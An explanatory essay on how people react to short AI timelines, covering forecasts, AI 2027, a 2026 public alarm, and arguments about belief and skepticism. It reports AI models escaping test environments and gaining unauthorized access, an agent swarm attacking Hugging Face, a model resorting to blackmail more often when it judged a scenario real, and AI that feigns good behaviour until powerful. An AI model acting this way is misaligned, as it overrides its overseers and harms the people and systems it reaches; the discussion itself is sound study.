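# Reactions to short AI timelines: anxiety, fatalism and the "tinfoil hat" problem

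## Short AI timelines and the alarm of 2026

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A set of probabilities over dates is more informative than a single year because it shows how unsure the forecaster is. A short timeline puts substantial probability on transformative AI within about five years. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some AI researchers, company heads and experienced forecasters hold short timelines, and some of them think the technology could kill everyone or end human control of the world.

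Other people find such forecasts hard to take in. They may dismiss the forecasts, half believe them and keep quiet, lose sleep over them, or decide that nothing they do will matter. In September 2026 one researcher's resignation brought the forecasts to a mass audience. Within a week the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, and the president of the United States had called the danger a hoax.

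### What a timeline dates

Forecasters who agree about the technology can still give very different years because they are predicting different events. A "superhuman coder" is, roughly, an AI that does the coding work of an AI researcher thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a person. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two more demanding milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" arrives at about the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

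The most familiar milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition, so each survey has to supply one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. Because the definition covers so many occupations, a system could be superhuman at coding and still fall well short of it.

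The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered a survey that asked about two milestones. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job fairly soon afterwards. The 69-year gap probably has more to do with how people interpret the two questions than with any theory of automation.

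A second source of confusion is the choice of a single year to stand for the whole forecast. Suppose a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, gives these invented probabilities for some milestone:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 14% | 86% |
| After 2050, or never | 14% | 100% |

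The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability of arrival first passes 50%. A journalist could report either year accurately, but a reader would be wrong to take "2028" to mean that the forecaster expects the milestone by then, because the forecaster sees a 70% chance that it will not arrive by the end of that year.

In AI forecasts the median often falls later than the mode, because a war, a new law or a shortage of chips can delay a technology by many years, while a breakthrough can bring it forward only by the time that remains. In 2025 the probability distributions for AGI's arrival on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027, with medians in 2031.

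### AI 2027

Short timelines reached a wide readership in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, published *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues built the forecast, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned it into a month-by-month story. In it, AI companies automate their own research, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) follows in 2027, and machines take over the economy within a year or two. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and the AI kills everyone; in the other, a slowdown comes in time. In a summary reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writers predicted that over the next decade superhuman AI would have an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution."

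By the writers' own count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched a podcast interview about it. Members of the team spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Millions more people later heard the story through a YouTube video.

Many of those readers presumably thought, mistakenly, that the group expected the world to end in 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes the scenario as a modal forecast, and none of its writers had 2027 as a median at the time. Lifland's median for AGI was at one point around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The writers were also far less certain than a story with named months can convey. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for superintelligence was 2027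 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165.

Part of the original model shows how much a forecast date can depend on a single assumption. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and, as their central estimate, a doubling time of 4.5 months. They put about 40% probability on steady doubling and about 40% on a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and infinitely many of them fit into 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), when the horizon becomes infinite. One forecaster required a horizon of a month and a half for a superhuman coder and another required ten years, but the faster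 curve passes both before month 45, as it would from almost any starting point. Much therefore depends on the 10% figure, for which there was little direct evidence.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures group has changed its dates more than once since then, and by November 2026 it had returned to 2027. The forecasters among Lifland and colleagues now all think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

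Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their models had given a less than 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Several simpler extrapolations in the same post put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. However, those extrapolations share much of their evidence, including company staff's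 own reports of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent methods would be.

A much larger group gives later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

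The "if" is easy to omit from a summary, but it changes the forecast. Half of 80% is 40%, so the expert figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median some years later.

The clearest comparison with the general public comes from a narrower question in the same round, about when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The superforecasters gave the earliest date, even though Todd found that their AI forecasts had been too slow over the preceding 18 months.

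The panel also rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, a measure closer to the idea of transformative AI. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 together. Although this is not a short timeline, it implies about a one-in-three chance that within 14 years AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

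Differing definitions do not explain the gap between these groups well. Top-expert-dominating AI is in most respects a harder target than the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it about even odds of arriving before 2028, while the median expert gives the panel's AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Some of the gap may reflect the six months between the two forecasts, when AI advanced quickly. The rest is disagreement about how quickly AI will advance from here.

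Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI attributes the difference between Erdil and Lifland partly to how much each thinks benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) reveal. Someone who thinks high scores are a poor guide to the messier work people do can expect AI to ace every test on schedule and still expect the wider change to take decades. Early in 2026, academic economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and members of the public forecast the state of the American economy in 2030. The median respondent in every group also expected substantial advances in AI but annual growth of 2.5%, only slightly above the official baselines.

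A layperson who wants to defer to the experts thus has to choose which ones. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and concluded that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, and that no group's forecasts were especially reliable. The lack of especially reliable forecasts doesn't justify ruling out an early date or planning on one.

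### September 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In the best-known case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) begins its account of the alarm on September 3, when OpenAI presented its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" moments after the company admitted that it was less and less able to control or even monitor the systems it was building.

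Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful; Coxon denied that this was a "marketing stunt".

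The posts made a narrower argument than the headlines did. Coxon argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

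Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The figure is one well-placed person's judgment rather than the output of a model, and it is a probability of disaster within a given period, not a timeline. Someone could hold this view and still think survival much more likely. Bensinger and Seetharaman open their account with the 10% but leave out the decade, which changes the figure's meaning considerably.

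Senator Bernie Sanders immediately agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would try to do. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

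Amodei's essay calls for "pacing", under which companies could go on training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming it. The plan has three steps: evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that even one or two extra years would be very valuable now. The same expectation of rapid progress underlies both Amodei's fears and the essay's hope of cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

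Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Bensinger and Seetharaman list the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as supporters. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". However, Huamani (2026) found in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

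President Donald Trump responded on September 14 in posts reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump in a phone call that there was too much alarm.

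Neither of them predicted that AI would fizzle out. Trump opposed a slowdown because it might let China overtake the United States in a technology he regards as vital. A person can thus believe that AI will soon be very powerful without believing that it may kill everyone, or take the danger seriously but expect it decades from now.

### Five reactions

Disbelief is the judgment that a forecast is false, or too outlandish to consider. Embarrassment is discomfort at being seen to take the forecast seriously. Together they make up what people loosely call the "tinfoil hat" problem, the difficulty of believing a forecast that sounds like a crank's, or of being believed about it. Worry is the kind of concern about a possible harm that people report to pollsters, and it need not cause distress. Anxiety is mental and physical distress about an uncertain threat, and it is clinical when it is lasting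 and disabling. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do, whereas pessimism is only the expectation that it will be bad.

One person can have several of these reactions, and none of them is evidence for or against the forecast. A programmer might lie awake over Hubinger's 10%, say nothing about it at work for fear of sounding foolish, and decide that writing to a senator is pointless.

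## When a forecast seems too strange to believe

A person can find nothing wrong with the argument for a short timeline and still be unable to believe it. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024), the London blogger Tobes recalls a country walk in the summer of 2017 when a Google DeepMind researcher said that AI able to do anything a person can do was coming soon and would be the most important thing humanity had ever done. Tobes did not really believe it, because it seemed very odd that so few people were talking seriously about such a large change. A year later, Tobes listened to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how an AI far cleverer than people might go wrong, while cycling around a park. It sounded like science fiction, and Tobes was more worried about sunburn.

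By March 2023 Tobes had grown more afraid and sat down with a friend to work out the probability of disaster. No new technology had ever killed humanity, so a good forecaster should want a lot of evidence before predicting that one will. But people gain power over the world through intelligence, and more powerful groups have suddenly devastated many indigenous peoples. When the friend asked for a number, Tobes said, "So maybe like 20%?" One part of Tobes expected everything to be fine and another was sure of disaster, so the 20% was a compromise that neither part believed.

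Even people who don't fear ridicule can find a forecast too strange to believe, which is the private side of the "tinfoil hat" problem. For some, what they believe depends on whom they talk to. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a published debate, put superintelligence decades away after talking with certain colleagues and less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. A journalist trained in philosophy found the alarmed and unalarmed camps each compelling on its own but couldn't hold both views at once, much as people see the duck-rabbit drawing as one animal or the other.

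Other people accept the conclusion and then distrust themselves. A commenter on a forum about AI risk wondered whether the shared fear was a kind of group mental illness, and whether a taste for abstract prediction and some sad childhood memories had brought the group together. But the commenter added that the ideas made sense, and made more sense in calmer, more grounded moods. That is reassuring about the commenter's health but is weak evidence about AI, because how calm or frightened people are is a poor guide to whether they are right.

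A forecast can also come to seem less strange over time. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, a writer who signs as Mike describes coming across *AI 2027* in May 2025, then moving on to books, a course and research papers. Within six months he had decided to move his career into AI safety, though he still expected readers to roll their eyes.

### The absurdity heuristic

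Most people treat a claim's strangeness as evidence against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, called this habit the absurdity heuristic. It usually works, because most claims that sound absurd are false, such as a claim that an object will fall upward or that a scheme will make its buyers rich quickly.

In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Yudkowsky describes when it is a mistake to reject a claim because it sounds absurd. Someone who knows the relevant laws and can calculate that a helium balloon will rise can ignore the fact that rising looks wrong. Good statistics should likewise outweigh a feeling that the conclusion is ridiculous. And the absurdity test fails altogether when the world changes too fast for experience to be a guide, as Yudkowsky thinks it does over any fifty-year period. In 1913 the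 radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling stock on the supposedly absurd promise that the human voice would be transmitted across the Atlantic before many years.

Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" would have done better to say "I don't know." That is a strong claim under a standard scoring rule, which penalizes forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so that confident mistakes are penalized most. Under this rule, someone who gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance does worse than someone who always says 50% only if more than about 15% of the predictions come true. Nobody has a full list of the absurd things people predicted in 1900, and the ones people remember are mostly the ones that happened, so Yudkowsky's claim is unproven and looks doubtful. But for someone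 who gives each prediction a one-in-a-million chance, the break-even point falls to about 5%, so strangeness can justify a low probability much more easily than a minute one.

Recent false alarms can mislead people just as strangeness can. In January 2020 a government economist told Tobes that the fuss about a new virus in China was an overreaction, as it had been with SARS. A few weeks later Tobes and some housemates rolled their eyes at another housemate who was carrying crates of canned food upstairs. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had better grounds for doubt in 2019, when he went to a dinner at OpenAI's invitation to argue that the company's caution about its GPT-2 model was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini judges that he was basically right, but being right about GPT-2 is little help in judging a model several generations later.

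Alexander defends the heuristic up to a point. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was indulging a bias. Alexander replied that every argument eventually relies on an appeal to absurdity. Even a careful estimate that the building would cost ten times its budget would still rest on the assumption that the Saudis had no secret way of building ten times more cheaply than anyone else. Nobody bothers to argue for that assumption, because the alternative is absurd and a person who questioned every such premise would never finish.

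Alexander admits that he has only a mediocre answer to the practical problem of when to look harder at a claim. He suggests that people make many predictions and count how often the events they gave a 1% chance happen, and that they occasionally check the facts on something they feel sure of. He also suggests asking why a claim came up. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because there is no reason to single out that number. The claim that AI may soon escape human control comes up because some of the people building AI say so, and anyone who dismisses it needs to explain why they would say so if it were false.

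### What a persuasive argument is worth

Alexander also made the opposing case, for ignoring clever arguments, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. Reading other cranks got him out of this cycle. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all had apparently overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood, for example, could hardly commemorate both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that his own sense of conviction about ancient history was worthless, and that he would believe the professors.

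Alexander calls this policy of refusing to let arguments change one's mind, in a field where one cannot tell good arguments from bad, "epistemic learned helplessness". He thinks it is right for most people most of the time, because otherwise any smooth-talking politician or swindler could convince them of anything. He is also glad that some people lack it, since only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Twelve years later he turned *AI 2027* into a story. This doesn't really contradict his policy, because he had always trusted his own reason except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. But many of the story's readers could not tell whether its arguments were good, just as he could not with Velikovsky's.

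Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a convincing argument should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader initially gives a claim a 2% chance of being true, and an argument of this kind would persuade them 90% of the time if the claim is true. How much the reader should update then depends on how often an equally good-sounding argument would persuade them of a false claim.

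Of 1,000 claims that each start with a 2% chance of being true, about 20 will be true and 980 false. If a reader meets persuasive arguments for 18 of the true claims and 20% of the false ones (196), then 18 of the 214 persuasive arguments, or about 8%, are for true claims. If the reader meets persuasive arguments for only 5% of the false claims (49), the share rises to 18 of 67, or about 27%.

| How often a false claim comes with a persuasive argument | Persuasive arguments for true claims | Persuasive arguments for false claims | Belief after hearing one |
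|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| 20% | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1.8% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The top row is Alexander's case, in which false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, so the reader's belief should not change. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can honestly say "I can't fault this, and I still don't believe it." A reader who ends at 8% has quadrupled their estimate in response to the argument, and 8% is a lot when the possible harm is human extinction.

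Readers can't tell from a feeling of conviction which row of the table applies, and there is reason to fear that it is one of the upper rows. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) points out that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for danger from AI, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against. A member of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time critics. Someone who thinks the case for AI risk has a one-in-a-million chance of being right does not spend a career refuting it, so the strongest objections may never be published.

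This kind of selection can make an argument much weaker evidence. Suppose that advocates of a false claim try twenty independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of persuading a given reader, and the reader hears only about one that works. The chance that at least one works is 64%. If the claim were true and each argument had a 90% chance of persuading the reader, at least one would almost certainly work. A reader who initially gave the claim a 2% chance should therefore raise that only to about 3%, rather than the 27% that would be justified if only one argument had been tried. Real arguments about AI overlap heavily, so the effect is probably smaller. A view can also be true even if its arguments were selected this way. The same colleague of Sempere's noted that defenders of evolution once kept a similar stock of replies to creationists.

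One way to lower the false-persuasion rate is to check a forecaster's track record, because skill at arguing does not reliably make someone good at predicting. A skeptical blogger who would normally have laughed at *AI 2027* read it only because Kokotajlo had made forecasts in 2021 that looked prescient four years later. But a good record supports only claims of the same kind. Sempere separates the questions of whether AGI will be a big deal, whether it will then cause problems, and whether those problems will threaten human existence. Someone who foresaw the growth of AI's abilities has earned much more trust on the first question than on the last.

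Intermediate predictions help for a similar reason. With the steady doubling in the original *AI 2027* model, the time horizon would reach four hours in 18 months. Anyone can compare that figure with test results, which could show the forecast to be wrong long before the dates that frighten people. Velikovsky's account of the Bronze Age could not be tested in this way.

Criticism from capable people who have the time and desire to find a mistake also helps. Kokotajlo and Lifland have debated Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, and the AI Futures group has published a reply to six of their theses. But the last speaker in a debate tends to sound right to onlookers, as Alexander's experience with Velikovsky illustrates. A debate is more useful when the parties agree in advance on what would change their minds. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes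 that people absorbed by AI doom use such a test and reconsider if 2028 arrives and life feels much as it does today.

### The comparison with conspiracy theories

Believers also worry that their view resembles a conspiracy theory. *AI xrisk* asks why anyone should take the danger more seriously than "some random conspiracy theory", and first points to the number of credible machine-learning experts who share the concern. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, thinks the likeness is real. He calls a machine that can do everything a dream, "unmoored from reality", and argues that other parallels with conspiracy thinking are easy to see once AGI is viewed this way. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that AGI differs from earlier "next big things", such as computers and the internet, because it does not exist.

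| Feature | Typical conspiracy theory | Short-timeline forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden plotters | A secret group explains the events | Companies openly say what they are trying to build |
| Response to contrary evidence | Believers treat it as part of the cover-up | Forecasters have moved dates both later and earlier, but some claims about deceptive AI are hard to refute |
| Dated predictions | Rare or vague | Common, often with probabilities |
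| Public data | Scarce, with much weight on leaks and coincidences | Many test results and models are public, but some evidence stays inside companies |

Short-timeline forecasts least resemble conspiracy theories when it comes to plotters. If anything, skeptics more often suggest a hidden motive, suspecting that the talk of doom is salesmanship. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it a story imposed by the AI industry. This suspicion need not be a conspiracy theory either. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) describes how companies could make such claims without any secret agreement. If OpenAI's chief executive says that the company's models could wipe out humanity and Anthropic's does not, OpenAI appears to have the better models, so each company has its own reason to join in. This theory explains the companies'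 statements better than it explains the people who leave. According to Mike, Kokotajlo gave up about $2 million when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely.

The comparison with conspiracy theories is strongest when no evidence could count against a belief. Some people argue that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. They can then take bad behavior as proof of danger and good behavior as proof of cunning, much as a conspiracy theorist treats an official denial as proof of a cover-up. The view is testable only if it predicts something that an honest, harmless AI would not do. One such prediction is that models will act differently when they think a situation is real. Mike describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail in 55% of cases when it judged that the situation was real and in 6% when it judged that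 it was in a test. The scenario was contrived, so the result does not show what models do in ordinary use, but it does show that researchers can look for this difference and that a small one would have counted against the theory.

### The record of failed doomsdays

Some writers compare AI warnings more broadly with every earlier prediction that the end was near. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cites Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who told the English in 1014 that the world was "nearing the end". Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that the AI version is no different from earlier ones and concludes that the warnings are less interesting for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

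The record of failed predictions is relevant because it shows that people are prone to believe such things on poor grounds, and it can supply a starting probability. If someone counts 200 failed predictions of doom and no successes, a common rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%. An argument with the 5% false-persuasion rate from the earlier example would raise that to about 8%, while one with a 20% rate would raise it to only about 2%. The failures are therefore a good reason to demand a better argument, but the argument being made still needs to be examined.

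Any tally of human extinction predictions will show only failures, because a correct one would leave no one to record it. Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, wrote in *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* (2022) that "doomsaying can't be vindicated, it can only be embarrassed". Philosophers disagree about how much reassurance survivors may take from having survived. Smaller catastrophes do leave witnesses, and their record is less comforting. Wulfstan was wrong that the world was about to end, but the Viking threat was real. The English king had already fled to Normandy, and within two years of the sermon a Danish king ruled England.

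How believable a short-timeline forecast seems also depends on which earlier cases it is compared with. Religious prophecies of the end of the world have always failed. Predictions of new technologies have a mixed record and have often come too early. Other possible comparisons are engineers' warnings about their own products and the arrival of a more powerful group among a weaker one, which troubled Tobes. A short-timeline forecast resembles all of these to some degree, and there is no rule for choosing the right comparison. How believers behave after a prophecy fails is a separate question from whether a forecast is true, because people can cling irrationally to true beliefs as well as false ones.

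### "Psychosis" and denial

Each side explains the other's views psychologically. Hamiel writes that Jacob Coxon had been "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". On this account, films about murderous robots make the danger feel familiar and therefore likely, people in a closed circle feed one another's fears, and writers who gain an audience by predicting doom keep predicting it. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, describes hysteria among overpaid young men who "got spooked by their own card tricks". Some insiders offer explanations that go back to old personal wounds.

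Some people who believe the forecasts attribute others' disbelief to denial. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer using the name A. Nobody argues that most people reject the case for expecting extinction because it threatens their worldview and is too overwhelming to take in, and that AI researchers reject it out of professional pride. *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving?* describes a search for reasons to lower a personal estimate of 42% for the chance of human extinction, and concludes that most dismissals were "more about individual psychology" than about AI.

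These accounts could all be accurate whether or not the forecast is true. People who enjoy science fiction would be frightened of AI, and people who dislike thinking about death would avoid the subject, even if AI were not dangerous. Since the psychology is about equally likely either way, Bayes' rule implies that learning about it should not change the forecast's probability. Alexander makes the same complaint about his own suggestion of asking why a claim came up, since it invites guesses about motives, and he thinks arguments from bias always fail.

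Psychology does affect how much weight other people's opinions deserve. Sempere noticed that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to raise people's estimates of AI risk, and he took part in a youth camp on rational thinking that separated people from their normal lives for long periods. He argues that isolation makes people more receptive to new ideas, right or wrong. If so, the agreement of a hundred people converted in such a setting is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments. Discounting their testimony takes a reader back to the probability that the rest of the evidence supports, not to zero. Likewise, the silence of skeptics who have avoided the subject is poor evidence of safety.

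More seriously, these diagnoses fit anyone, as Lifland noticed in his own thinking. He suspected worried AI experts of reaching a convenient conclusion, since it made their own field the most important in the world, and he suspected worried non-experts of not knowing enough to be worried. Once he saw that he had a reason to doubt either group, he gave both reasons little weight. He also listed motives of his own that had nothing to do with the truth, including his wish to have children and his dislike of Yudkowsky's style.

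A. Nobody's essay shows how someone can avoid answering an objection by treating it as denial. It classes "There are too many unknowns" with the "psychological defense mechanisms" people use to protect themselves. But this is also an ordinary argument, which Sempere makes in detail: pandemics, wars and broken supply chains are more likely to delay AGI than to hasten it, and the more confident a forecast is, the more the unknowns should pull it back toward 50%.

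### The skeptics' case on its merits

Hamiel's arguments are better than his essay's title suggests. One, from mid-September 2026, is that predictions of imminent doom assume a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, and that nobody has evidence of one. METR later estimated that AI had helped to double Anthropic's pace. This weakens Hamiel's objection but doesn't remove it, because a runaway process would have to keep accelerating after the easier gains were gone.

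Whether it would do so is one of the main points in dispute. The skeptical blogger who respected Kokotajlo's record noticed that arguments about this tend to be circular. An optimist about progress concedes that current models lack something, such as a good memory, and expects AIs that do research to supply it. The skeptic answers that AIs can't yet do the research because they lack that ability. The blogger also argued that progress in open-ended fields such as robotics depends on human guidance at every step, so a self-improving AI would have to wait for people. Evidence from inside AI companies can count for or against these claims about how research works.

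Hamiel also complains that believers never explain how AI would kill everyone, and that "figure it out" is a description of magic. This is unfair to *AI 2027*. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a detailed passage from it about biological weapons that spread silently and drones that hunt down the survivors. Believers also reply that nobody can say in advance how a much cleverer opponent will win. This reply has some merit, but the less a forecaster can say about the route to disaster, the more the forecast rests on the general premise that greater intelligence brings overwhelming power, which a doubter can reasonably reject.

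Hamiel makes a sound criticism of a report on extinction risk from AI by the research organization RAND. Its researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely create a threat of extinction, but added that they "could not rule out the possibility". Hamiel objects that nobody ever rules out destruction, and that readers mistake the admission for a substantial probability. He is right that failing to rule out extinction does not support a figure such as Hubinger's 10%, which needs its own argument. He also fairly complains that surveys combine extinction with "disempowerment", a loss of human control that people might survive. He puts his own probability of disempowerment above zero.

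Some objections do not rebut the forecast. Bode denies that software is about to gain human-level awareness, but Hubinger did not mention awareness in his warning, and an AI could pursue a harmful goal effectively without feeling anything. Bode also says that the people giving the warnings lack the credentials. That is hard to maintain because, as Mike notes, they include Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military uses of AI. It may well do so, but this is an argument about priorities, and the forecast could still be correct. Bode does take AI-assisted cyberattacks and new biological weapons seriously, and Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, similarly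 distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

Sempere, who shares much of the concern, raises the most searching doubts. He distrusts long chains of reasoning with fuzzy concepts. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. Defenders of high estimates reply that disaster could happen in many separate ways and that breaking the question into steps makes the estimate too low. Sempere suspects that they are partly right, and would give each possibility some weight instead of treating the reply as final.

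He also accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but not that we can infer much from this about the next few systems, whose failures may come early and in milder forms. He adds that many of the older arguments were about imagined machines that do not much resemble the systems companies now train. And AGI could matter as much as the industrial revolution while people still adapt to it as they did to electricity.

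In January 2023, Sempere gave a 40% chance that advanced AI able to seek power would be feasible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He thought probabilities of 70% or 80% for catastrophe within a lifetime were probably wrong. He also thought the gap between those figures and his own did not matter very much in practice, except that it made him somewhat keener on precautions, such as bunkers, that would also help against other disasters.

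## The social cost of repeating an extreme forecast

Someone who settles on an estimate like Sempere's 10% still has to decide whether to tell anyone. George Rosenfeld helps run the AI and biosecurity programs at Coefficient Giving, which funds work on catastrophic risks. In April 2026, after two years of working on AI, he wrote *A personal letter on transformative AI* to his friends and family. He told them that AI might soon do practically everything people can do, and that this might turn out very well or leave everyone dead or powerless. He admitted he wasn't sure he should share this, but it felt "strange, and lonely" to hold such views and keep them from people he cared about.

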